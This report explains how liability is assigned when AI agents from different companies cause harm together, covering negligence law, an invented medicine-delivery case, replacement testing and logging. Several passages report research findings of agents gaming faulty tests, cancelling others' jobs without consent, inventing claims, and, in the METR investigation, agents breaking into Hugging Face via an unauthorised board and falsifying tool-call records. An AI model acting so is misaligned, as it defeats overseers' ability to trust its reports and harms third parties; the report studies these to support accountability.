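# Assigning responsibility when AI agents built by different companies cause harm together

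## The companies involved, the basic law and a case to follow

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps and can act on other systems, for example by ordering goods, paying for them or sending messages. Businesses now connect agents built by different companies. A buyer's agent can find a product, agree a price with the seller's agent and have a carrier's agent arrange delivery, and no person has to read the messages between them. If someone is then hurt or loses money, a court, an insurer or the companies themselves must decide who is responsible. Sometimes one agent plainly malfunctioned, but the harder cases involve interaction harm, which agents cause together even though each met its specification when tested alone.

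Even a single agent can leave it unclear who should pay. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, retells a case the *New York Times* reported in March 2026. A man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a corporate sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. The blame could fall on the man, who gave a loose instruction, or on the companies that supplied the agent. If an agent had also handled the sale, roughly twice as many parties could have been to blame, and they might have included companies that neither side had heard of.

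### Who stands behind an agent

A person who uses an agent sets the goal and lets the software determine how to reach it. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, call this "solution autonomy". They add that an agent can use software tools and recruit other AI systems, and that it acts directly on the outside world, for instance by starting a transaction. By contrast, when a chatbot drafts an email, the user still decides whether to send it.

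Several companies are usually involved in one agent. The model developer trains the general-purpose AI model that the agent runs on. The builder designs and supplies the agent, often using another company's model. The deployer is the business or person that puts the agent into operation for its own purposes, and the user is whoever gives the instruction, which may be the deployer, a member of its staff or a customer. More companies can be involved. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, describes a healthcare provider that orders a diagnostic system from a contractor. The contractor obtains access to a model from its developer, a data firm helps prepare material for further training, and another firm writes the surrounding software.

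The labels vary between texts. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the European Union's AI Act distinguishes providers of general-purpose models, providers of AI systems and deployers. The Act's system provider corresponds roughly to the builder. Reed and colleagues use "deployer" for a company in the middle of the chain that adapts a model to a particular purpose, and call the business at the end the user.

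No company in the chain knows everything that matters. Reed and colleagues observe that model developers know the limits of their models but not how customers will use them, while the businesses using the models know the use but may not know the limits. Some risks come from the way the suppliers' technologies interact and may appear only once the system is running. In *The Perils of Agency* (2026), an interview study of agent developers, 8 of the 35 participants raised unclear accountability as a concern. One worked on a system that combined different teams' agents, which made it hard to pinpoint responsibility when an action failed. Participants also disagreed about whether to hold users responsible. One called the agent "just a tool for the office worker" and would blame the worker, while another would not want a company to fire an employee over an agent's mistake.

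More companies become involved when one agent passes work to another. An orchestrating agent splits up a task and chooses other agents to do the parts. Each point where an instruction, data or a result passes from one agent to the next is a handoff. In a 2026 post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, Srinivasan describes the simplest form of the problem, in which an agent built by company X hands off to one from company Y, which calls a third from company Z, and their interaction causes harm. If the orchestrating agent picked the other two during the task, no person approved the combination, and the deployer may not know which agents worked on its behalf.

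When agents interact on a shared platform, its operator could also be held responsible. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) argues that letting agents interact there without restriction or moderation is a safety decision, and that a court can assess whether the operator took reasonable care, just as it would if a developer left out a content filter. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) ties the operator's risk of liability to how much control it exercises, and adds that courts have rarely held platforms liable for encouraging the wrongs of others.

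### How the agents find and message each other

Agents from different companies need a common format to interact, and two open standards provide one. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data. A company runs a server that offers functions for the AI model to execute, information for it to use and ready-made prompts. Since the 28 July 2026 version, each request has included the protocol version, the identity of the requesting software and a list of its capabilities. The main software kits have close to half a billion downloads a month, according to the release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

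The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets one agent hand a task to another. An agent publishes an agent card, a structured description of what it can do and how to reach it. Another agent reads the card and delegates a task without a person acting as go-between. In 2025 the Law Commission described this kind of dealing as a possibility, writing that a traveller's agent "might" negotiate a room price with a hotel's agent. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) reports that by August 2026 more than 150 organisations backed A2A, companies were running it in supply chains and financial services, and shopping agents were using it to deal with merchants' agents over prices and orders.

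*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for programmers, describes two features of A2A that matter for liability. First, a message consists of parts, each of which can be plain text, raw bytes, a web link or structured data (named fields that a program can read without interpreting a sentence). Second, the standard treats the receiving agent as opaque. The sender gets the card, a task number and the task's status, but can't see the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan. An agent can therefore send a correctly formatted warning without being able to see what the receiving agent does with it.

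### The law in outline

An AI system has no legal personality, the Law Commission points out, so nobody can sue or prosecute it, and a claimant has to find a person or company to sue instead. The Commission is concerned that "liability gaps" will open, meaning harms for which nobody is liable, although it adds that people and companies also cause such harms. Yao notes that under a California statute known as AB 316, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot rely on the system's autonomy as a complete defence. Like most law on the subject so far, the statute fits a single agent better than a chain of them.

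That leaves the ordinary law of contract, negligence and defective products. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, concluded in July 2026 that this law can generally deal with harms from AI and that England needs no separate regime. This view is largely untested because, as Whittaker acknowledges in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, very few cases about liability for AI have reached the courts.

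The taskforce expects companies in an AI supply chain to allocate liability among themselves mainly by contract, according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) lists the usual instruments, which are warranties, caps on liability and indemnities (promises to cover another party's loss). But a contract generally binds only the parties to it. An agreement between a hospital and its software supplier can shift a loss between them, but it cannot take away the claim of a patient who never signed it. As a rule, it doesn't give that patient a claim either.

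Negligence is the main route for a victim who has no contract with the company at fault. The claimant must prove four things:

- **Duty:** the defendant owed the claimant a duty to take reasonable care.
- **Breach:** the defendant fell short of that standard.
- **Causation:** the breach caused the harm, and harm of that kind was reasonably foreseeable.
- **Damage:** the claimant suffered an injury or loss that the law recognises.

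The law has long allowed negligence claims against companies further up the supply chain than the seller. In *Donoghue v Stevenson*, the 1932 case of a snail in a bottle of ginger beer, responsibility fell on the producer, not the retailer. Breach is often hard to prove when a company has been careful. The Law Commission imagines a household robot whose makers tested it rigorously and followed every applicable standard, but which injures an infant while cleaning, for reasons nobody can establish. A court could well find that this general kind of injury was foreseeable, but the makers might still win, because they breached no duty if they took all reasonable precautions.

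Under strict product liability, the claimant must show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but doesn't have to prove carelessness. Gabison and Xian explain that in the United States the defect may lie in the design, manufacture or warnings, and the claimant can sue anyone in the supply chain. For design defects, however, some courts ask what safer designs were available, which makes the test more like negligence. Harm caused by a service usually leads to a negligence claim instead, and whether software counts as a product or a service depends on the facts.

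How far strict liability covers AI agents therefore varies by jurisdiction. In England, Whittaker reports, it currently covers AI inside physical goods such as robots but probably not software alone, though the Law Commission is reviewing the point. A new European Union directive that takes effect in December 2026 makes it easier to claim for defective commercial AI software. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Ryan Calo says that US courts are unlikely under current law to impose strict liability on AI makers if the courts regard AI as socially useful. According to the taskforce's statement, "the risk of harm lies where it falls" if a victim can show neither fault nor a defective product, which means the victim bears it.

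### The medicine case

In an invented case, a clinic, a pharmacy and a courier firm each use an agent. Company A built the clinic's agent, company B the pharmacy's and company C the courier's. The clinic, pharmacy and courier firm are the deployers, and A, B and C are the builders. One or more model developers may have supplied the models the agents run on.

The clinic's agent orders a patient's medicine from the pharmacy and chooses standard delivery, which has always left time to spare. This time the pharmacy's agent substitutes an equivalent product that, unlike the usual one, must stay cold. It records this in a free-text note attached to the order. The courier's agent reads only the structured fields, none of which includes temperature, and holds the parcel for a day to combine two delivery routes. The medicine spoils, the patient is hospitalized, and the damages come to $600,000.

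All three agents had passed their builders' tests, and on the day all three did what their specifications required:

| Agent | Builder | What the specification required |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic's agent | A | Order medicines so that they arrive in time, by standard delivery where that is fast enough |
| Pharmacy's agent | B | Fill orders, substitute an equivalent product where permitted, and note any special storage needs |
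| Courier's agent | C | Follow the structured fields of the order, deliver within the promised time, and combine routes where possible |

A, B and C have no contract with one another, and the patient has no contract with any of them. The patient therefore needs to find a careless company or a defective product among at least six businesses. Each of the three builders can produce clean test results.

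### The questions for an investigator

Whoever decides who pays for the patient's injury, whether a judge, an insurer's claims handler or a lawyer for one of the companies, has to answer several questions, and the order matters. For instance, arguing about B's fault is of little use until someone has established what B's agent sent.

1. Did the harm come from the combination of the agents, or did one of them simply make an error?
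2. What did the agents send one another, and what did each of them do with it?
3. Which companies stand behind each agent?
4. Was any of those companies careless, or any of the agents defective, even though all three met their specifications?
5. Did that carelessness or defect cause the injury, given that the other agents contributed to it as well?
6. If more than one company is liable, what share of the $600,000 does each of them bear?
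7. Can a company that has paid recover any of the money under a contract or from an insurer?

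## Telling an interaction harm from one agent's error

An investigator needs to know early whether the harm came from one agent's mistake or from the way several agents interacted. If the courier's agent had misread the delivery date, the patient's lawyer could concentrate on company C and the courier firm. If the interaction of the three agents spoiled the medicine, the investigator won't find one that malfunctioned. An experiment can often distinguish these cases, provided someone can still run the agents.

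### Replacing one agent at a time

The replacement test has four steps:

1. **Test each agent alone.** Give it exactly the inputs it received on the day and compare its actions with its specification.
2. **Replay the exchange.** Run all the agents together from the same starting point, many times, and count how often the harm recurs.
3. **Replace one agent.** Put a reference agent in its place, meaning another agent that does the same job and whose behaviour the investigator understands. Leave the others unchanged and repeat the runs. Then restore the original and replace the next agent.
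4. **Compare the counts.** See which replacements remove the harm or make it much rarer.

The answer depends on the choice of reference agent. A like-for-like reference agent does only what the original agent's specification requires, while a stricter one also takes some further precaution. If only a stricter agent prevents the harm, the original may have done everything its specification required. The investigator should therefore try both.

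In the medicine case, all three agents pass when tested alone. Suppose the medicine still spoils in nearly every replay. Replacing any agent with a comparable one changes nothing, because another ordering agent also picks standard delivery, another pharmacy agent also substitutes the product and writes a note, and another courier agent also ignores the note and holds the parcel. A stricter replacement for any one of them saves the medicine. The ordering agent could always pay for same-day delivery, which leaves no time to hold the parcel, the pharmacy agent could check with the clinic before changing to a product with different storage needs, or the courier agent could read free-text notes. No specification required any of these precautions. This pattern points to an interaction harm.

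Other results would have meant something else:

| Result | Meaning, with an example from the medicine case |
|---|---|
| One agent fails when tested alone | That agent made an error. For example, the pharmacy's agent left out the storage note that its specification requires. |
| All pass alone, but the harm does not recur on replay | There is no diagnosis yet. The cause could be a rare output, a change in one of the agents or a missing input. |
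| A like-for-like replacement of one agent removes the harm | The original has a fault that its tests missed, or it made an unusual choice that its specification allowed. For example, other courier agents combine routes but never hold a parcel overnight. |
| Only stricter replacements remove the harm, and they work in more than one position | This is an interaction harm. |
| Only a stricter replacement in one position removes the harm | Only that agent could have prevented the harm, so its specification may be too narrow. |
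| No single replacement removes the harm, but replacing two agents together does | Either agent was enough to cause the harm. For example, the pharmacy's agent had also booked the collection a day late, so the medicine would have spoiled even without the courier's delay. |

If replacing an agent removes the harm, that agent made a difference to the outcome. The law applies its own tests to decide whether the agent counts as a cause and whether any company was careless.

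### The $23 million book

In April 2011, two simple pricing programs, neither of them an AI agent, provided an unusually clear example of an interaction. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, by the biologist Michael Eisen, describes how a member of his laboratory went to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print 1992 book. Used copies on Amazon started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91.

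Eisen watched the page and worked out the rules. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price to 0.9983 times its rival bordeebook's price. Some hours later, bordeebook reset its price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Each full round therefore raised both prices by nearly 27% (0.9983 × 1.270589 is about 1.268). The factors fit the prices he recorded. Applying them in turn to $1,730,045.91 gives $3,536,674 after five updates, and Eisen saw bordeebook's price reach $3,536,675.57 at the end of the following day.

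The price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook followed to $134.97. A spiral starting at $134.97 would have needed about 51 rounds to reach the peak, or roughly seven weeks at one round a day.

Both rules made commercial sense. Profnath presumably had a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than its competitor. Eisen guesses that bordeebook did not have one and planned to buy profnath's if an order came in, so it needed a margin. Neither rule alone makes prices rise without limit. If a rival keeps its price at $100, profnath's program settles at $99.83 and bordeebook's at $127.06. A programmer who tested either program against fixed prices would have found nothing wrong.

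The replacement test gives the same pattern as in the medicine case. If profnath had used a program that undercut bordeebook's price by 1%, prices would still have risen by about 26% a round. To stop the spiral, profnath's program would have had to undercut by more than 21%, because 1 ÷ 1.270589 is about 0.787. If bordeebook had used a program that added 10% to profnath's price instead of 27%, prices would still have risen by nearly 10% a round. But a price ceiling in either program would have ended the spiral, and Eisen points out that neither had any such check.

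### The Flash Crash

The book case was easy to diagnose because it had only two participants and anyone could see their prices. The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 involved thousands of participants, and its cause was still disputed years later. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large US companies, lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and regained nearly all of them in the next fifteen minutes.

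Two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated the crash. Their staffs issued preliminary findings after twelve days and a joint report on 1 October, according to *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler* (2010). *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the joint report's account. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, in an already nervous market, a mutual fund group started an automated program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price, so heavier trading would make it sell faster even while the price was collapsing.

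Fast-trading firms and other buyers absorbed the sales at first, but by 2:45:28 buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, under 1% of the level at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard then paused trading for five seconds, after which prices steadied and began to recover. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded that "there was no one culprit".

The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), defended the sale on the day the report came out. It said the seller accounted for less than 5% of sales during the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, and made more than half of its sales while the market was rising again. The joint report's figures fit the second point, since the program had sold only about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts by 2:45.

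In April 2015 the CFTC accused another trader, Navinder Sarao of London, of using an algorithm to put close to $200 million of downward pressure on the E-mini price for over two hours before the crash. He was spoofing, which means placing orders with no intention of trading, to mislead others about supply and demand. He later admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance between sell and buy orders. The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) puts his orders at 20–29% of the sell side of the market before he cancelled them at 2:40 p.m. Eastern time.

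That was about two minutes before the steepest fall began. In *The Flash Crash* (2016), Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin studied the full set of orders to the millisecond and thought it highly unlikely that Sarao had caused the crash. They found little or no relationship between order imbalances that far from the current price and later price movements, and thought the large sale and the unsettled market were enough to explain the crash. They could not rule out that some trading programs had reacted to Sarao's orders. They also found that a growing delay in trade reporting began at about the same time as the crash, but could not yet tell whether it was a cause or a symptom.

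Nobody could run a replacement test on the 2010 flash crash. Aldrich and colleagues explain that they built a simulation because analysts cannot recreate the day and do not have the trading programs' specifications. Looking for abnormal behavior by a participant would not have been enough either. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the fastest traders bought and sold in the same relation to price changes during the crash as on the three previous days. An investigation that ended in October 2010 would have missed Sarao's orders, though relying on the 2015 complaint might have led an investigator to give them too much weight.

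### Experiments with groups of AI agents

Researchers can repeat an experiment many times, which makes it easier to tell an interaction harm from one agent's error. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) is the closest match to the medicine case. It compared giving each of several users a separate agent with having a single agent coordinate for all of them. It tested five AI models in 77 scenarios where users shared a limited resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar.

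Teams of separate agents did worse than the coordinator in all four settings. When the agents shared a computing budget, teams using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for the coordinator. Many agents in the larger teams did nothing. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

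In the clinic setting, an urgent patient could be seen only if an agent moved a routine appointment and rebooked the displaced patient. When the facts about urgency arrived over several calls, Opus 5 teams did both in 70.2% of cases and the coordinator did both in 84.6%. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, the rates were 56.9% for teams and 92.6% for the coordinator. Missing information explains only part of this. In 57% of the cases that Opus 5 teams missed, the agent handling the patient had every relevant fact by its last action.

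A third setting closely matches the pharmacy's unread note. Agents arranged a joint food order or booking, and one user had a particular request. In some scenarios the request was safety-related, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. In 94–99% of completed orders, the request had been sent to the agent that placed the order, but it had entered that agent's working context in only 47–67%. When it had not, the group's order was much less likely to meet the request.

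Paliskara and colleagues come closest to showing true interaction harm, because much of the shortfall arose while each agent was pursuing its own user's request. But GPT and Qwen agents also often cancelled or shrank other users' computing jobs without consent, and more than half of the Claude teams' food and travel episodes included at least one invented claim about a person. The researchers did not establish that either behaviour caused the poorer results.

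In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied a different weakness, in which nobody checks the combined result. They asked either one agent or a team to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The team had a manager, which divided the work into modules, and eight coders, all running on the same model. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No solution could meet both targets, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

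With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent did. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and about one point with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, so a small gap on one task did not predict a small gap on the other.

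The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole system or notice that it endangered patients, and less likely to try to fix it when they did notice. Across the models, single agents had an average advantage of 24 points, which fell to about four once the analysis accounted for whether any agent had tested the system, discovered the harm and tried to fix it. This explanation fits the news recommender less well.

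This is mostly interaction harm, since a coder can finish its module as instructed while the assembled system remains dangerous. It becomes more of an individual fault when an agent sees the danger and explains it away. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system and have the manager write a shared safety specification. Agents from unrelated companies have no common manager to do either. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, warns that interactions between organisations' agents can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can reach.

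In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on programming problems. Each problem included a faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions told every agent not to tailor its code to the tests, and to report a task it could not complete. The share of agents that cheated was 7% among those working alone and 94% among those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

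These agents broke an explicit rule, so this is individual misconduct made worse by the other agents. The models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The main lesson for an investigator is that the first step of the replacement test, testing an agent alone, has to include everything the other agents sent it. An agent given an empty record of its teammates' work would usually pass, while the same agent given the record it actually saw would usually fail, so testing with an empty record can make plain rule-breaking look like an interaction harm.

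### How the diagnosis goes wrong

**The agent available for replay may not be the one that acted.** In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran agents for two weeks on software that let them rewrite their own instructions and memory files, and upgraded that software partway through. In the medicine case, B might have moved the pharmacy's agent to a newer model before anyone learned that the patient was ill. If that agent now flags cold products differently, a harmless replay is weak evidence about the original order. The investigator needs the model version, instructions, memory and surrounding software as they were when the agent acted. Small differences in these can change what an agent does. In one of Vaid's experiments, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated when their instructions included a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Among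 team agents without that sentence and with an empty record, 4 of 68 did.

**An unchanged agent can act differently from one run to the next.** Paliskara and colleagues reran food and travel episodes in which the group had failed to respect a user's request. With nothing changed, 45.5% of the Opus 5 episodes and 30.3% of the Sonnet 5 episodes succeeded. When the researchers allowed only a lead agent to place the order, 47.4% of the Opus 5 episodes succeeded. Without the unchanged reruns, this restriction would have appeared to fix nearly half the failures. By contrast, blocking the order until the agent had read its messages raised the success rate to 73.1%.

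A single successful run after replacing an agent proves very little. If the unchanged exchange succeeds 45.5% of the time, five successes in a row will happen by luck about 2% of the time, assuming the runs are independent. The investigator needs enough runs with the original agents and with each replacement to compare success rates.

**The specification is too narrow.** Repetition cannot solve this problem, because whether a harm counts as an interaction harm depends on what each company wrote in its specification. B's agent had to note any special storage needs, so it passes a test that looks only for a note. It would have failed if the specification had required a warning in a form the courier's agent could read. C's agent passes because it had to follow the structured fields. If it had also been required to deliver medicines in usable condition, the same delay would have been its error.

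A builder could exploit this by promising very little in its agent's specification and then blaming every failure on the combination. The investigator should compare each specification with the job the deployer bought the agent to do and with the messages it was likely to receive from other agents. A courier firm that carries medicines, for example, should plan for ones that must stay cold, because it will eventually receive one.

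## Reconstructing what passed between the agents

The replacement test works only if the investigator can give each agent exactly the inputs it received on the day. Those inputs come from execution logs, which are time-ordered records of an agent's inputs, actions, tool calls (its uses of other software) and handoffs. In the medicine case, no single log covers the whole exchange. The clinic, the pharmacy and the courier firm may each hold a log of part of it, and so may A, B and C if they host the agents.

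### What a record of a handoff should contain

| Element | What to record |
|---|---|
| Sender and recipient | The particular running agents, since one company may run hundreds of copies |
| Instruction | The task, in its exact words or fields |
| Data | Every field, note and attachment, with the version of the message format |
| Output | The recipient's reply and any action it took |
| Time | When the message left, when it arrived, and whose clock supplied each time |
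| Model version | The model, instructions and settings in use at that moment |
| Authority | Who allowed the agent to act, and within what limits |

An agent's authority is easy to overlook when reconstructing an exchange. Reid and colleagues describe a purchasing agent with a spending limit of $20,000. Its owner lowered the limit to $10,000 during a negotiation that lasted several days, but the agent had checked its authority only at the start and closed a deal above the new limit. Without a record of that check, the deal would look like an ordinary purchase.

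A log should also distinguish what an agent received from what entered its working context. In Paliskara's experiments, a user's request often reached the agent that placed the order without entering that agent's working context. The invented log below shows this distinction for the medicine case. Each entry would also include the agent's version and an identifier for the whole job.

| Entry | Time | Event | Content | Who holds the record |
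|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mon 09:02 | Clinic's agent sends an order to pharmacy's agent | Usual medicine, standard delivery. Authority: clinic's rule for repeat prescriptions | Clinic, pharmacy |
| 2 | Mon 09:04 | Pharmacy's agent changes the product | Equivalent product. Authority: prescription permits substitution | Pharmacy |
| 3 | Mon 09:05 | Pharmacy's agent sends the order to courier's agent | Fields: address, weight, deliver by Wed 17:00. Note: "Keep at 2–8 °C" | Pharmacy, courier firm |
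| 4 | Mon 09:05 | Courier's system prepares its agent's input | Fields: address, weight, deliver by Wed 17:00. Note: none | Courier firm |
| 5 | Mon 14:30 | Courier's agent plans the route | Hold parcel until Tuesday. Authority: standing rule on combining routes | Courier firm |
| 6 | Tue 16:10 | Courier delivers the parcel | Delivered within the deadline | Clinic, courier firm |

The cold-storage note disappears between entries 3 and 4. The pharmacy can prove it sent a warning, but only the courier firm has the entry that shows what happened to the warning, and that entry may count against the firm.

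### Joining the logs and detecting changes

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does. Its basic unit is a span, a timed record of one operation, and the spans from one job form a trace. Its conventions for AI agents define shared names for operations, such as calling an agent or running a tool, and for details such as the model in use.

A trace identifier links the spans. The first system to handle a job generates a long random number and sends it with its request. Each later system writes the number in its log and passes it on. An investigator who has all three logs can search for that number and put the spans in order, because each one refers to the span that triggered it. But a company can replace an incoming identifier, and some do so at their boundary for security. The investigator then has to match the logs by order number, time and content.

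The conventions also omit message text by default because it may be private. *TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) measured the effect of such omissions using 312 generated records of simulated agents updating a ticket, document or order. In 216 of them, one component picked the wrong item, later components processed that item correctly, and a final check revealed the mismatch. With full records, five AI models identified the step where the error began in 33.8–97.2% of cases. With only the fields that map directly onto OpenTelemetry's conventions, the models still detected almost every failure but found its origin at most 0.5% of the time. Companies can and need to record more than this minimum, because no model found any origin when the records lacked the content of the agents' decisions.

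Hashing helps reveal whether anyone has changed a log. A hash is a short fingerprint that software calculates from an entry's contents, and changing a single character produces a different one. If every entry includes the hash of the entry before it, then after someone changes entry 3, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 4. A company that controls the whole log could recalculate all the later hashes to hide a change, so it should regularly give the latest hash to an outsider.

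A digital signature is a mark that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. If the courier's system had signed a receipt containing the hash of the message in entry 3, the courier firm could not plausibly deny that the message arrived. But as Reid and colleagues point out, a signature commits a company to its record without proving that the recorded event happened.

### How well software can find the failing agent

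Logs can be very long, so researchers are testing whether AI models can identify which agent caused a failure and at which step. An early benchmark, Who&When (2025), used 184 failed runs of multi-agent systems that human experts had labelled. The best method for identifying the agent was right in 53.5% of cases, and the best for identifying the step was right in 14.2%.

By February 2026, the method in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) could correctly identify the agent responsible for a failure about 77% of the time and the step responsible 29–52% of the time, depending on the set of runs. In October, *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) still found the step much harder to identify than the agent with every method it tested.

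Incomplete records explain some of the errors. For *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failed runs with their inputs, settings and tool records. With all of this, their standard method correctly identified the agent at fault 65.9% of the time and the step 30.3% of the time. With outputs alone, those figures fell to 54% and 17%. Rerunning the system from the suspected steps raised accuracy in identifying the step to only 33.3%.

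*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) focuses on handoffs. Its software checks whether the receiving agent introduced an error, passed one on or repaired it. In one run, a program correctly found that Braintree and Honolulu were the US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart, but the next agent misread the result as Honolulu and Quincy. Over 1,228 failed runs, checking handoffs identified the faulty step 2.2–11.1 percentage points more often than asking the same model directly. The software might still miss the cold-storage note, because it records no finding when the receiving agent does not use a source.

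Some high scores on failure attribution are misleading. *Who&When Pro*, a successor to the 2025 benchmark, contains 12,326 runs in which the researchers replayed a successful run up to a chosen point and then introduced an error. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) found that this procedure can leave clues to where the error is. In one game-playing agent's runs, the written reasoning stopped right after the planted error, so picking the last step with any reasoning located the error 99.7% of the time. Models that Xu and Gao trained on these runs scored at least 99.7%, but lost 31–99 points once plausible reasoning was added after the error. Three models without this training scored 56–59% on the original runs. Similar clues may explain part of the high scores on single-agent runs, which *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out of its tests because attribution on them is "nearly saturated".

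Xu and Gao also examined a benchmark in which several agents could be at fault. GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, named exactly the right set of agents in 20.7% of conversations. On a more lenient measure, it scored 50.0%, compared with 49.2% for blaming every agent. Newer models may do better.

Even a much better model would need a definition of the right answer, and the benchmarks use different ones. Who&When uses the earliest error whose correction would have saved the task, while Chen and colleagues use the point at which failure became inevitable. Suppose an investigator counts every unhelpful choice in the medicine case as an error. Under Who&When's definition, the investigator would attribute the failure to the clinic's agent, because it acted first by choosing standard delivery, but under Chen's, to the courier's agent, because it held the parcel. Each company could therefore commission the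 analysis that suits it. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) likewise found that a failure often has several plausible attributions.

Some models also name a culprit when the evidence can't support one. Zhu and Pu gave five models records that fitted two origins equally well and told them to answer only if the evidence supported a single origin. Two of the models still named one every time. Investigators can use these models to decide where to look first, but a model's answer isn't proof of fault.

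### When one company holds the records

An investigation in the summer of 2026 had an advantage over the medicine case because a single company held nearly all the records. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then let a researcher from Redwood Research and two staff members of METR, an independent AI evaluator, work on its premises for six days in total. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they reconstructed.

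The investigators relied mainly on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted on a message board they were not supposed to have, and on about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and written reasoning. By tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them, the investigators established that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. They could also show when agents joined, which ones assigned work to others and what reasons the agents gave. The agents' main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's scoring worked.

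The records still had gaps. The transcripts did not give the times of individual actions, so the investigators estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. To estimate how much was missing, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that they had slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

In about 7% of the transcripts, agents falsified the record of some tool calls, although METR found only small tests of the technique. Hashing or signing the transcripts would not have exposed the false entries, because both protect an entry only after the system has written it.

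There was also far too much for three people to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to AI agents, using about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. One of these agents overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the published account. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it. OpenAI also chose the first set of about 285 transcripts, and supplied a broader set of 1,196 after METR pointed out the limits of the earlier data. The investigators needed three visits, even though OpenAI cooperated and could retrieve almost everything.

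### When three companies' logs disagree

Nobody in the medicine case can give an investigator access to everything. Each company decides what to hand over unless a contract or a court compels it, and each would prefer the records to point to another company. Suppose the pharmacy's log shows the order leaving with the note at 09:05:00, while the courier firm's log shows it arriving without one at 09:04:10. Several explanations are possible:

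- **The clocks differ.** If both entries describe the same message, the courier's clock was at least 50 seconds behind the pharmacy's, because a message cannot arrive before it leaves. Other messages between the two companies that day should show a similar difference.
- **There were two messages.** The pharmacy's agent may have sent the order first and the note later. Message numbers would show this.
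- **Something in between removed the note.** An ordering platform may have converted the message to another format. In that case both logs are accurate, and the investigator needs the platform's log as well.
- **Someone changed a log afterwards.** The investigator can compare the entries with any hashes that the companies gave to outsiders at the time.

A signed receipt would settle most of this, because the investigator could calculate the hash of the pharmacy's copy, including the note, and compare it with the hash in the receipt.

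Two accurate logs can also conflict because the companies use words differently. Reid and colleagues warn that a "deadline" field may mean one thing to the sender and another to the recipient, even when both use the same message format. For the pharmacy, it could be the time by which the patient needs the medicine, and for the courier firm, the time by which the parcel must reach the clinic. Reid and colleagues recommend that companies agree on the meaning of important terms in advance. The companies should also agree whose reading is final, so that a dispute does not stall while each insists its own agent acted correctly.

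### Who has to keep logs

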